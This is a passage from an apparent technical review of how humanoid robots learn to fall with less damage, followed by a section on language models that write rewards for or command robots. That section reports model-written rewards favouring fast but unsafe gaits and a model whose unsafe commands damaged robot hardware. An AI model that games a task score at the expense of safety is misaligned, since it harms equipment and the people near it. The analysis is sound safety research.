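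During training, the arm slowly lowered the ropes supporting the humanoid by 2 cm, until they carried almost no weight. With this schedule, 20 minutes of training on a treadmill doubled the robot's walking speed. When the arm stayed high throughout training, the reward rose quickly, but the policy came to rely on the ropes and failed once the arm was lower. The robot fell often and learned more slowly if the arm started low.

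That humanoid, ToddlerBot, is 56 cm tall and weighs 3.4 kg. The team chose it partly because it could train unattended without damaging itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about damage to bigger machines. The arm can carry only 5 kg. Hu and colleagues suggest an industrial arm or an overhead crane for full-size humanoids, but have not tried either.

Another solution is to keep random exploration off the robot. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with the Booster T1 humanoid in *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning*. The physical robot carried out only the policy's average action, while the policy tried random variations in a learned model of the robot. This model combined the standard equations of motion with a neural network that predicted contact and friction forces. After each walk of up to eight seconds, the program updated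 the model and the policy.

The starting policy had failed on the real robot. After 80 to 590 seconds of recorded walking, the robot stood more upright and moved more smoothly. The sessions still took several hours and many battery changes, because the robot had to wait for each update. They also required a motion-capture system to measure the robot's height.

Huang and colleagues do not report how many times the robot fell, and they acknowledge that errors in the policy still make these trials risky. The program stopped an attempt when measurements such as tilt or speed passed set limits, and an operator could also stop it remotely. The robot then went into damping mode before walking back to the start under its factory controller.

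Full-size humanoids can now also get up after many falls, although they learn this in simulation. *ReLoco* (2026) describes a single policy that walks, runs and stands up on the humanoid Tiangong 3.0, without any training on the robot. Over 47 recovery tests, the robot stayed on its feet five times and got up by itself after 34 falls. In the other eight tests, the hardware's protection system activated immediately, so the policy had no chance to recover. A humanoid that practised by falling would need someone to deal with each such shutdown, as well as any damage.

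## Policies trained to fall with less damage, 2015 to 2026

Full-size humanoids still fall, and an unpadded one may need repairs after a single fall. Some researchers therefore train robots to fall with less damage. A fall-protection policy can use the motors to absorb energy on the way down, spread the landing over several parts of the body and keep the head off the floor. The policy has very little time to act, because a mild push topples a standing full-size humanoid in roughly 0.8 to 0.9 seconds.

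### Planned contact sequences

In 2015 Sehoon Ha and Karen Liu presented an algorithm that plans a fall as a series of contacts, so that the robot slows down gradually. In a 2015 Georgia Tech account, Liu explains that robots could already compute a softer landing but could not move as quickly as a cat. The planner accounted for the hardware's limits. According to The Robot Report, its responses ranged from a single step after a gentle nudge to a roll that breaks a fast fall. Ha and Liu tested it in simulation and on the BioloidGP humanoid.

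A 35 kg robot whose centre of mass drops freely by 0.6 m reaches 3.4 m/s and has about 120 N·s of momentum. If one contact removes all of it in 10 milliseconds, the average force is 12 kN. Spreading it equally over three contacts, each lasting 10 milliseconds, lowers the average force in each to 4 kN. Gravity adds some momentum between contacts, so the real reduction is smaller.

The planner needed 1 to 10 seconds to find a sequence, far longer than a fall lasts. In *Learning a Unified Control Policy for Safe Falling*, Kumar, Liu and Ha (2017) replaced it with a learned policy that ran in real time. The policy had a separate network for each body part that could hit the ground next, and it picked the part whose network predicted the best outcome. Both methods handled only falls straight forwards or backwards.

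Ma, Farshidian and Hutter (2023), in *Learning Arm-Assisted Fall Damage Reduction and Recovery for Legged Mobile Manipulators*, removed that restriction for ALMA, a 58 kg quadruped with an arm. They penalised collisions, changes in the momentum of each body part, and "yank", the rate at which the force on a part changes. Like the deadline reward of Rudin and colleagues, the reward for standing up applied only at the end of an episode, here the last two seconds.

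The team compared the policy with two emergency responses, damping mode and freezing the joints, over 2,560 simulated falls. The policy reduced impacts on the trunk and the trunk's acceleration. It reduced the peak force inside the joints only slightly compared with damping mode, although Ma and colleagues describe high stress on the drives as a common cause of damage in heavy robots. The arm also helped the robot get up, which it did in 98.9 per cent of simulated falls, compared with 95.2 per cent for a policy that kept the arm tucked in.

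### Detecting the fall

A fall-protection policy needs a signal to take over from the walking controller. A signal that comes too early may make the robot fall when it could have kept its balance, and one that comes too late leaves it no time to move.

Ma and colleagues left fall detection to whichever controller was running. To prepare their policy for a late signal, they switched off the simulated motors for 0.04 to 1.5 seconds before the policy took over. Strauch and colleagues at Disney Research deliberately put their robot into unstable positions and did not build a fall detector.

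Meng and colleagues built a fall predictor for SafeFall, their system for the Unitree G1. They simulated 81,920 walks with one to three problems in each, such as a push, a slip, a trip, sensor noise or a delay of up to 0.2 seconds. A small neural network with a memory of recent readings then learned to recognise falls from the robot's tilt, rotation speed and joint movements. It makes 50 predictions a second.

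There is no exact moment at which a stumble becomes an unavoidable fall, so the team trained the network only on the clearer cases. When a run ended in a fall, they labelled the first two thirds as safe and the last fraction of a second as falling, and left out the part in between. For example, if the robot hit the ground after 3 seconds, the first 2 seconds counted as safe and the last 0.2 seconds as falling.

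The table compares several labelling rules. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe time steps that the network classified as falling, and the warning is the time from the first detection to the landing.

| Part labelled as falling | Unclear part ignored | False-alarm rate | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 0.2 s | No | 0.35% | 0.18 s |
| Last third of the run | No | 4.1% | 1.22 s |
| Last 0.1 s | Yes | 0.04% | 0.29 s |
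| Last 0.2 s | Yes | 0.06% | 0.41 s |
| Last 0.4 s | Yes | 0.16% | 0.70 s |

With the 0.2-second window, ignoring the unclear part gave fewer false alarms and more warning. Meng and colleagues highlight a result of 0.06 per cent false alarms and 0.41 seconds of warning, which leaves time for about 20 policy steps. They attribute this result to a 0.1-second window in the text but list it under 0.2 seconds in their results table.

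The 0.06 per cent error rate applies to every time step, so at 50 predictions a second it would mean nearly two wrong predictions a minute if the errors were evenly spread. They probably cluster around violent stumbles, which are far less common in ordinary walking than in the test runs. The predictor raised no false alarms when people gently pushed the physical robot, but the team does not say how many pushes it tried. A walking controller with a different gait needs a newly trained predictor.

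When a robot is disturbed during a move, returning to a stance can be better than falling. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) describes a system for acrobatic moves that can finish the move, abort it and return to a stance, or fall protectively. In its tests, aborting returned the robot to a stance in 89 per cent of cases under moderate disturbances and 62 per cent under the strongest. Under the strongest disturbances, a robot that carried on completed the move in only 15 per cent of cases and hit its head in 62 per cent, while protective falling met its own safety criterion in 96 per cent.

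The system also warned of falls 30 to 60 per cent earlier than a predictor trained on final outcomes, at the same rate of false alarms per attempt. By the time the outcome is certain, the robot often can no longer land upright. A test on the humanoid LimX Oli covered 13 side flips, which is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, according to the paper.

### Weighting impacts by fragility

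A walking reward can penalise ground contact by every part except the feet, but other parts hit the ground when a robot falls, so the designer has to decide which ones should take the impact.

Strauch and colleagues use a penalty proportional to

Σ(w꜀f꜀)²

where f꜀ is the contact force on part c and w꜀ is its sensitivity. The sensitivity is 4 for the head, 3 for the shoulders, 2 for the elbows and 1 for the pelvis and legs. This follows the order of damage in the team's earlier tests. A 1 kN blow to the head costs as much as a 4 kN blow to the pelvis. Because the formula squares the force, splitting a blow equally between two equally sturdy parts halves the penalty.

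The team tested the weighting by treating a simulated battery pack on the robot's back as fragile. With a sensitivity of 5 for the battery and 1 for everything else, the force on the battery exceeded 811 N in 5 per cent of falls. With equal weights, it exceeded 3,322 N in the same share of falls. In at least half the falls, the battery took no force.

The Disney policy also has to finish in a pose that the user chooses, either for appearance or to make standing up easier. The reward for the pose starts at zero and rises during the fall, so the policy deals with the impact first. Protecting the battery still made the final pose less accurate, raising the average error in the joint angles from 0.32 to 0.42 radians.

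SafeFall's penalty on contact force is

(1/N)Σwᵢfᵢ + 0.3 max(wᵢfᵢ)

where fᵢ is the force on part i beyond that part's own weight, and N is the number of parts touching something. The weight wᵢ is 1,000 for fragile parts such as the head and hands, 1 for parts such as the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for sturdy parts such as the torso, thighs and elbows. The examples below show how it works.

| Landing | Average term | Peak term | Penalty |
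|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 N on the torso | 1,000 | 300 | 1,300 |
| 1,000 N each on the torso and a thigh | 500 | 150 | 650 |
| 2,000 N on the torso and a light touch of an elbow | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| 10 N on the head | 10,000 | 3,000 | 13,000 |

The penalty for a light tap on the head is ten times the penalty for a hard landing on the torso. Dividing by N encourages the robot to spread the load, but the division can also lower the penalty when the load has not been spread. In the third example, touching the ground lightly with an elbow lowers the penalty by 38 per cent, even though the torso takes the same blow. SafeFall also penalises forces inside the joints and torque above a motor's rating. A light touch does not reduce those penalties, so the robot probably gains less from it in practice.

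Rewarding a particular way of falling can teach a robot to fall in a way that would damage it. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025) first tried rewarding a simulated G1 for bracing itself with its arms. The robot pushed its arms straight against the ground, which would probably break the joints of a real one. A straight arm cannot fold, so it must stop the body over almost no distance. Ma and colleagues avoid fully stretched arms on ALMA for a similar reason, although other researchers have proposed stretched arms for small humanoids.

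Shi and colleagues then dropped that reward and penalised contact forces, joint speeds near the end stops and excessive torque. The policy learned to bend each of the robot's arms into a triangular brace, which distributes the impact over several joints, and to spread the robot's legs to lower its centre of mass.

Wang and colleagues rewarded forearm contact when they trained a falling policy for their padded humanoid. They also rewarded the robot for copying a person who had practised falling in the same padding, and this probably kept it from bracing with straight arms. Without these demonstrations, their training did not produce useful falls. Meng's and Shi's teams got useful falls without any demonstrations, so demonstrations are helpful but not essential.

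The teams also disagree about which parts to protect. Meng and colleagues treat the hands as among the most fragile parts of a G1. Shi and colleagues' policy put more force on the wrists than holding a fixed pose did, but less on the head, torso and pelvis. That may suit a robot with simple hands but not one with delicate fingers.

### SafeFall's results and their baselines

Meng and colleagues trained the falling policy in short episodes of 40 steps, or 0.8 seconds, so that the impact made up a large part of each one. In the first stage, the robot had a simplified body shape and started in random poses just above the ground. In the second stage, it had its full body shape and started from states that the predictor had classified as falling.

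The team then compared SafeFall with three other responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls with starting speeds of up to 4 m/s. The table gives average peaks.

| Response | Joint torque | Joint force | Contact force | Head or hand contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running the walking policy | 613 Nm | 4,096 N | 4,036 N | 99% |
| Hold an upright pose | 402 Nm | 3,064 N | 3,132 N | 82% |
| Damping mode | 304 Nm | 2,844 N | 3,138 N | 56% |
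| SafeFall, first stage only | 295 Nm | 2,360 N | 2,768 N | 43% |
| SafeFall, both stages | 132 Nm | 1,361 N | 1,279 N | 0.7% |

SafeFall's main results are reductions of 78.4 per cent in joint torque, 66.8 per cent in joint force and 68.3 per cent in contact force, compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk. Damping mode is a fairer baseline, because any robot that can detect a fall can switch to it. Compared with damping mode, the reductions are 57, 52 and 59 per cent.

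These are still large improvements. With SafeFall, the torque on the worst-loaded joint averaged about 2.5 times its rating, compared with 5.7 times in damping mode. The team thinks actuators often survive three to five times their rating. The standard deviation of SafeFall's peak contact force was about 1,000 N, so some falls were much harder than the average.

Most of SafeFall's improvement came from the second stage of training. After the first stage alone, it was only slightly better than damping mode on joint torque, and worse on joint torque relative to each joint's rating.

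Meng and colleagues also tested the falling policy with a walking controller it had not been trained with. Compared with damping mode, the policy reduced peak joint force by 48.9 per cent, from 4,780 to 2,444 N, and peak contact force by 50.0 per cent, from 5,287 to 2,644 N. The reduced contact force was still about twice as high as in the main test.

On the physical G1, the team pushed the robot from several directions, made it step off a 30 cm platform and tripped it while it ran at 3 m/s. The peak impulse, measured with motion-capture cameras, was 286.1 N·s over 0.1 seconds, 22.1 per cent less than the 367.1 N·s in damping mode. This reduction is close to the 18 per cent reduction in simulated impulse but much smaller than the reduction in simulated contact force.

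The ratio is more useful than the absolute values, which look too high. A 35 kg robot that drops 0.6 m has only about 120 N·s of momentum to lose, and running at 3 m/s would raise that to about 160 N·s. The calculation may have added the movements of separate body parts. Meng and colleagues do not report how many physical falls they measured. They also limit SafeFall to flat or nearly flat ground, although they expect stairs and ledges to cause some of the worst damage.

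### Why fighting a fall can add damage

Shi and colleagues tested four responses on a simulated G1: cutting all torque, holding the default pose, continuing with an ordinary trained policy for standing and walking, and their own falling policy. They ran each of 162 combinations of pushes, walking speeds and motor failures about a hundred times.

They measured contact force, the kinetic energy of the moving parts, and what they call actuation impulse, which is the speed of a joint when it comes within 5 per cent of either end of its range. A high value suggests that the joint is about to slam into its stop.

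Cutting the torque was worst on all three measures. The ordinary policy produced a higher contact force and actuation impulse than holding the default pose, even though it was working to keep the robot upright. The falling policy had the lowest contact force and kinetic energy. Holding the default pose had the lowest actuation impulse, probably because the falling policy moves the robot's arms and waist to brace the body.

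Shi and colleagues do not isolate why the ordinary policy did so badly. One likely reason is that it moves the robot's limbs quickly to recover, so they can hit the ground or reach their stops at high speed. Another is that its training included little useful data from a robot lying on the floor, if its training episodes ended when the robot fell, as is common.

The motor control can then add to the impact. The torque at each joint follows the rule

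τ = K(a − q) − Dω

where a is the target angle, q the actual angle, ω the joint's speed, K the stiffness and D the damping. Suppose K is 100 Nm per radian and the ground stops an arm 0.4 radians short of its target. The motor keeps pushing with 40 Nm on top of the load from the impact. A stiff joint also makes the limb and body behave more like a single mass, which raises the peak force.

Without any torque, a joint swings freely until it hits something. Damping mode sets K close to zero and keeps D. In the SafeFall tests D was 10, so a joint turning at 3 radians per second meets 30 Nm of resistance. At that speed, the damping absorbs 36 J over 0.4 seconds, about a sixth of the energy that a falling G1 releases. This probably explains why damping mode is gentler than no torque, which matters when an operator is deciding whether to cut power.

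Studies name these responses differently. Ma's and Strauch's teams use "freezing" to mean locking the joints, whereas Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, use it to mean applying no torque. Freezing in either sense did badly in tests, but for nearly opposite reasons.

### Falling and standing up with one policy

The way a robot lands affects how easily it can get up, so some teams train one policy for both landing and getting up. Xu and colleagues also trained their Unified Fall-Safety Policy to prevent falls. They started with five video-based recordings of people falling and getting up, and kept only a few key poses from each. Reinforcement learning filled in the movement between the poses, with penalties for collisions and sudden changes in force.

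Every recording shows a complete fall, so a robot that only copied them might fall unnecessarily after any small loss of balance. The team therefore created shortcuts by joining an early moment in a fall to a later pose of similar height, from which the robot could stand up straight away. They then trained a single policy on 4.5 million examples. While the policy runs, a second network regularly picks the stored key pose that best suits the robot's current movement.

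In simulation, the policy reduced blows to the trunk compared with cutting the torque, but the evidence that it protects the joints is weaker. The average peak force inside the joints was between 41 and 43 N for all five versions of the method compared, with a standard deviation of around 20 N. Adding the damage penalties lowered the average only from 41.9 to 41.0 N, which is too small a change to support the paper's statement that the penalties significantly reduced peak impact forces.

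The physical tests measured whether a G1 could stand up, not how hard it landed. On a mat, the policy and Unitree's own stand-up routine both succeeded in all ten attempts. On a slippery surface, the policy succeeded in eight of ten and Unitree's routine in seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (Azulay, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added a depth camera so that a G1 could react to stairs and platforms. In simulated falls over varied terrain, the robot stood up and stayed up in 90.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 71.2 per cent without the camera. The earlier policy of Xu and colleagues succeeded in only 19.3 per cent of attempts in the same test, although it had stood up in more than 90 per cent of attempts in its own study. Success rates are therefore hard to compare between studies, even when they share authors.

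The physical tests also showed that standing up is an incomplete measure of safety. Azulay and colleagues switched the policy on only after the robot had tilted by 20 degrees, to make sure it was really falling. After some sideways falls and diagonal pushes towards stairs, the robot stood up using the policy without a camera, but its upper body had already hit something in an unsafe way. With the policy that used a camera, the robot made more recoveries without such contact, but there were only five trials per setting.

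*ReLoco* reports the largest set of physical recovery tests covered here, on the 64.5 kg Tiangong 3.0. The policy had no failures in the 34 falls where it stayed active, but with so few falls the true failure rate could be as high as about 8 per cent. Another eight kicks triggered the hardware's protection system, and counting them as failures gives a success rate of 34 out of 42, or 81 per cent. These shutdowns may also have excluded some of the hardest impacts, and the team did not measure how hard the kicks were.

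When people kicked the robot while it was walking or running, it stayed up in 16 of 21 trials, fell and resumed its movement in four, and shut down in one. In a balanced set of 30 falls from standing, it took 2.6 seconds on average to get up.

The *ReLoco* results are about recovery more than protection. The policy learns to walk and get up, with penalties on torque, joint acceleration and joint limits, but nothing in its reward directly penalises a hard landing. Getting up can also strain a robot. In simulation, an older policy called HoST stood the Tiangong robot up in 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.0 for ReLoco, but its motors did more than three times as much mechanical work and typically reached their 400 Nm limit.

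### Counting broken parts

Most of these studies use simulated force as a substitute for damage. Lower force should mean fewer breakages, but the relationship depends on where the force acts, how long it lasts and how many earlier impacts the part has taken. A 2 kN load may be harmless when spread across a torso panel but destroy a camera. The reward weights don't account for these differences, since they reflect replacement cost, importance or past experience rather than measured strength.

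Fewer papers count physical falls and failures. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) reports that its robot fell 38 times on surfaces including concrete and unpaved roads. The only hardware damage was two failures, from loose screws and glue. The table compares this robot with those above.

| Robot and protection | Physical falls | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|
| 42 kg humanoid, no padding | 1 to 3 | Cracked housings, damaged circuit boards, broken actuators |
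| Same model, padded | More than 30 | None visible |
| Berkeley Humanoid, sturdy light body | 38 | Two failures, from loose screws and glue |
| 16 kg Disney biped, falling policy | Number not given | None noticeable |
| 35 kg G1, SafeFall | Number not given | No repair count |
| 64.5 kg Tiangong, *ReLoco* | 38, plus 9 shutdowns | No repair count |

The comparison for padding is the strongest, because Wang and colleagues tested the same model of robot with and without it. But thirty falls without damage are still compatible with a true damage rate of up to about one fall in ten. Several of the researchers work for EngineAI, which makes the robot.

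No equivalent test exists for the falling policies. The Disney biped survived falls into ten different poses after people pushed it with a stick, but the team did not run matching physical falls without the policy. A direct test would involve dropping identical robots, some running the policy and others in damping mode, until something broke. The expense probably explains why the researchers rely on simulated forces instead.

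### Robots built to survive falls

A sturdier robot doesn't need a fall detector or a correct decision in the last half second. Padding works even when the power fails and no policy can help. Wang and colleagues' padded humanoid still worked after they cut its power during a dance and in the middle of a front flip, sent it tumbling down a long staircase and dropped it from a second-storey platform.

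The researchers used simulated falls to decide where to put the padding and how thick to make it. Pressure-sensitive film on the robot showed that the padding reduced the area exposed to more than 10 MPa from 675 to 143 cm², and the median pressure from 19.5 to 11.3 MPa. Padded joint modules survived more than forty drops from 1 m, about twice as many as bare ones. The padding did not restrict the joints or noticeably heat the motors during ten minutes of walking.

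Making the metal parts thicker is less attractive, because extra weight adds to the energy of a fall and the load on the motors. Making the whole robot smaller reduces both. If every dimension doubles, the mass increases eightfold and the drop doubles, so the robot releases sixteen times as much energy but has only eight times as much material to absorb it. ToddlerBot, the 3.4 kg humanoid that trained on elastic ropes, would release about 8 J in a fall from standing, compared with 206 J for a G1-sized robot.

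A design that survives falls also saves time. After most falls, the Berkeley Humanoid was ready to continue within 3 to 5 seconds. But it has no arms, so it lacks some of the parts that other humanoids damage. A small or armless robot may be ideal for learning to walk but unable to do the work people want from a full-size humanoid.

Mechanical protection and control can also work together. When the open-source humanoid in *AGILOped* (2025) detects a fall, it quickly moves its arms backwards to reduce the impact. Wang and colleagues fitted thicker pads to their robot's knees and trained it to land on them first. They have not yet tested how the padding ages under heat, humidity and repeated blows, and the robot's cameras and laser scanners remain exposed.

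## Language models that train or command robots, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers have given large language models work that robotics engineers used to do, such as writing reward functions, running training or sending movement commands to robots. A policy may then reach a physical robot before anyone has checked which behavior it was rewarded for.

### How Eureka chooses a reward

*Eureka* (2023) describes an algorithm that automates reward design. A language model receives the simulator's source code and a description of the task, then writes several candidate reward functions as code. The algorithm trains a policy with each candidate and scores each policy on the task, for example by how closely it matched a target speed. It then adds the best reward function and its training results to the prompt, and the model writes a new batch. After a set number of rounds, the algorithm keeps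 the reward function whose policy scored highest.

The loop selects rewards by task score alone. If that score measures speed and a falling gait is faster than walking, the loop will keep a reward that produces the falling gait. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) recognised this problem in *DrEureka*. A policy can often score higher in simulation by overexerting the motors or moving unnaturally, so the loop tends to favour rewards without safety terms.

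The feedback has a similar gap. In one DrEureka example, the model received the task score, the episode length and the value of each reward term during training. If no term measures impact, a falling gait that doesn't trigger the termination rule will look like a success, with long episodes and a high score.

### Running with and without a safety instruction

DrEureka adds a safety instruction to the prompt. Ma, Liang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write a reward for the Unitree Go1 to run forward at 2 m/s. The instruction explained that the policy would run on a real robot. It asked for a level trunk about 34 cm above the ground, smooth leg movements, small changes between commands, and joints that stay away from their limits. GPT-4 wrote

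R = e^(−|v − 2|) × e^(−5|h − 0.34|) × e^(−5g) × L × e^(−0.1|Δa|)

where v is the forward speed in m/s, h the trunk height in metres, g a measure of tilt and Δa the change in the policy's output. L is 0 if any joint is past its limit and 1 otherwise. When the prompt contained only the speed target, the final reward was

R = e^(−(v − 2)²/2) − 0.25|Δa| − 0.25|ω|

where ω is the trunk's rotation speed. The table applies both formulas to three example motions with steady commands, a level trunk and no rotation. It also gives the task score for one step, e^(−(v − 2)²/0.25), which ignores everything except speed.

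| Motion | Task score | Reward without the instruction | Reward with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.70 m/s, trunk at 34 cm | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| 1.83 m/s, trunk at 19 cm | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 2.00 m/s, one joint past its limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Because the safer reward multiplies its terms, a robot can't make up for bad posture with speed. A 20-degree tilt alone cuts the reward by more than 80 per cent.

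The team then trained a policy with each reward, without domain randomization. In simulation, the policy trained without the safety instruction was faster, at 1.83 m/s compared with 1.70 m/s, but it dragged the robot's hip and three of its feet along the ground. With that policy, the physical Go1 fell on its face at the starting line. With the policy trained with the instruction, it averaged 1.21 m/s.

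The simulated robot scraped along instead of repeatedly dropping its body, so its dragging gait is not quite a falling gait. It still shows that a model-written reward can produce a fast, unnatural gait that scores well on the task but fails on hardware. The experiment compares only two final rewards, so it gives little idea of how often this happens.

GPT-4's safer reward still does not account for impact and has no terms for collisions, torque or joint acceleration. The human-written reward that the team used for comparison penalised all three, and its collision penalty was as large as the maximum reward for matching the target speed. GPT-4's reward discourages dragging because dragging lowers or tilts the trunk, but it does not directly penalise a robot that stamps its feet while holding its trunk level.

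The prompt also doesn't show exactly what the reward penalises. GPT-4's prompt for a second task, balancing on a yoga ball, included instructions to put safety before performance and to penalise jittery or fast actions that might burn out the motors. The final reward penalised large commands and sudden changes in them, but not torque or heat.

### Sixteen policies on one robot

DrEureka also has the language model choose the ranges for domain randomization. The program changes one physical quantity at a time, such as friction, and records the range in which the initial policy still works. GPT-4 then chooses narrower ranges within those limits. The team generated 16 sets of ranges and trained a policy with each.

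When GPT-4 chose ranges without these limits, 15 of the 16 policies moved the physical robot in jerky and dangerous ways. Many immediately triggered the protection system for the motors' power supply. The result was the same when the team gave GPT-4 very wide limits, such as up to 10 kg of added or removed mass.

With the tested limits, the 16 policies averaged 1.66 m/s on the physical robot, compared with 1.32 m/s for a policy trained with human-designed settings. The best of the 16 averaged 1.83 m/s and completed the 5 m track every time.

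Ma, Liang and colleagues ran all 16 policies on the robot because they had no good way to choose between them in simulation. Each policy had trained under different physics, so the simulated scores were not comparable. They list the lack of a selection method as a limitation. Without one, researchers can't properly test whether a policy is dangerous until they run it on the robot.

### Claude and other models with legged robots

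By 2026, language models could manage more of the process. Berman and colleagues at Anthropic tested a range of models on simulated versions of the Go2 quadruped and G1 humanoid. Depending on the test, the model set motor torques directly, wrote a controller in Python, trained a policy by reinforcement learning or steered an existing walking policy. In the reinforcement-learning tests, the model had up to four hours and chose the reward, the training environment and the neural network's design.

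Berman and colleagues report no high-impact or falling gait, either in simulation or on the physical robot. This is weak evidence that such gaits are unlikely, because the tests gave them little chance to appear. The reinforcement-learning tasks for legged robots were about standing up, so a policy got no reward for lunging across the room. For walking, the models wrote controllers for the simulated Go2 instead of training policies. The researchers also do not report impact forces, which could have revealed hard landings.

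The models were also not very good at training legged robots. GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the best policies, but no model got the G1 to stand up from a collapsed position. Claude Opus 4.6 never got the Go2 to stand when its starting positions included lying on its back.

Direct motor control is even less practical on a physical robot. Berman and colleagues estimate that it would need about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. A standing full-size humanoid can topple in less than a second, so it could fall before the next command arrived. The researchers paused the simulator between commands to remove this delay.

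The incidents on the physical Go2 came from bad steering. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was guiding the robot using a camera view with a crosshair in the middle. It detected a small bin but treated the path as clear because the bin appeared left of the crosshair. The robot walked into the bin, caught a leg in it and dragged it a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the robot.

In another test, the robot had to find a table marked with a blue X. Grok 4.1 Fast detected the table's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging towards the door. The researchers stopped the robot before it damaged itself or the door. Either incident could have happened even with a gentle gait, because the language model was choosing where the robot went.

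Models are also shortening the time between writing code and moving a robot. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 connect to a robot dog and program it. The model completed four tasks in under ten minutes. In an earlier phase, a team of people using an older Claude model had needed about three hours for the same tasks. During that phase, a runaway robot almost hit one of the teams.

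In the later tests, a researcher only set up the equipment, entered the first prompt, approved the model's commands and let it move on to each new task. The model used the robot's existing low-level control and did not train a gait. If models start to train gaits this quickly, approving each command will offer little protection unless someone also examines the reward and the resulting motion.

### GPT-6 Astra's trials on physical robots

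The clearest reports of hardware damage under a language model's control involve robot arms. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 on tasks such as stacking bowls and inserting tubes. The trials show what can happen when a language model commands a robot, but they did not test learned gaits.

In the main tests, Astra used camera images to choose where each gripper should move next. Ordinary software then rejected unreachable targets and planned the joint movements for reachable ones, but it did not guarantee that a movement was safe or free of collisions.

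In simulation, Astra completed an average of 22.5 per cent of its attempts across 42 tasks, which put it ahead of all 40 publicly listed robot policies. It was much weaker at precise or fast movements. In one attempt to build a tower, it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block.

Zhang and colleagues stopped the tests on physical robots after Astra repeatedly issued unreasonable or unsafe actions. Some of these actions damaged hardware, but no one was injured. They do not specify which parts broke or how many incidents there were. They kept 33 trials across 12 tasks, and only one, a bowl-stacking trial, fully succeeded.

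Those trials are a selective sample, so the success rate does not reliably measure Astra's ability. The researchers had the impression that Astra understood the tasks more reliably than it carried them out safely. Ranking first in simulation therefore did not guarantee safe movement, just as the fastest simulated gait in the DrEureka comparison failed on the Go1.

Astra also sent walking, turning and grasping commands to a mobile humanoid. In two recordings the robot walks to an object and picks it up, and in one it sits down first. Zhang and colleagues did not calculate a success rate, and the recordings do not show how the robot's low-level controller carried out the commands.

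### Can a model catch a bad policy?

In principle, a language model can also make training safer by adding penalties an engineer forgot, reading every training log and stopping a bad run at any hour. Work from 2026 covers some of these uses, but offers little evidence that a model can spot a policy that would damage hardware.

Models can certainly write strong penalties for falling. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives a reward that Claude wrote for a simulated humanoid:

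R = 3.5 tanh(v) × u × d + u + 0.8d + 0.5q − 0.8|z| − 0.6p − 8b − 8e

Here v is forward speed, and u, d and q are scores for uprightness, heading and height. The penalties are for vertical speed (z), hopping (p), a low body (b) and ending the episode early (e). A fall can therefore subtract 16 points or more, which would strongly discourage gaits that lead to falls.

The same penalties may keep the robot from learning to walk. Suppose the three posture scores run from 0 to 1. A robot that stands still earns 1 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.3 points per step. If it tries to walk at 0.3 m/s and its scores for uprightness and heading drop to 0.5, it earns about 1.65, even before penalties. Standing still is a local optimum, as it was for ANYmal when its penalties were too high.

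A more successful reward design for the humanoid in the same work rewarded forward speed separately, regardless of posture. This makes the first steps easier to learn but brings back the incentive to lunge.

In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an AI agent working on quadruped locomotion picked out reward terms in openly available code, then ported and tuned them rather than writing a reward from scratch. Such terms are likely to be better tested than new ones, but retuning them can still weaken a penalty that protects the hardware.

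*PhySA* (2026) describes a system that can change the reward during training, whereas Eureka keeps it fixed once the search is over. At set points, the system reviews the training statistics and edits individual reward terms if progress has stalled. Timing matters for penalties on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A fixed penalty tends to destabilise learning if it starts too early, and if it starts too late, it can't correct a jerky gait that the policy has already learned. If the robot keeps falling while its reward rises, the system might not treat progress as stalled, so it could leave the reward unchanged.

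Showing a model a video of the robot is not a reliable solution. *PhySA* reports that four commercial models that can interpret images gave higher aesthetic scores to jerkier walking. The average correlation between jerk and score was 0.66, over about 100 pairs of episodes per model. The models apparently mistook energetic limb movements for confident walking. Their scores also tended to agree, so a second model might well repeat the first one's mistake. The models were scoring appearance, and they might have given better answers if asked directly about damage.

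Some evidence suggests that newer language models can recognise a failing policy while it runs. Berman and colleagues had models supervise a trained robot-arm policy and either accept or replace each action. On three tasks that the policy could not do alone, Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 followed it less than older Claude models did. But on familiar tasks, every model made the results worse by interfering. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on those tasks because it overrode good actions too often.

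Another approach is to have the model write something that people or software can check before training. According to *MimicAgent* (2026), model-written rewards are brittle and often fail to follow the instruction. In its system, the model instead writes a reference motion for the trunk and feet, and policies trained on these motions worked on physical robots. An engineer can spot a lunge by playing back a reference motion much more easily than by reading a reward formula.

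*From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) automates part of the check, so far only in simulation. GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 generate formal rules about how a gait should behave over time, and recordings of expert gaits supply the numbers in those rules. For example, a rule might require the trunk to stay above a certain height, and the reward would then depend on how far above that height it stays. The program discards any rule that the expert gaits systematically break, but the recordings can't add a rule that neither model proposed, such as a limit on landing force.

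## How trials on physical robots are staged and stopped

A policy that works in simulation can still break a physical robot within seconds, so careful teams test a new policy on the hardware in stages and decide beforehand how they will stop it. Few publish the whole sequence. Some stages are described in methods sections, manufacturers' manuals and laboratory safety rules, while others seem to be unwritten practice.

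### Replay in a second simulator

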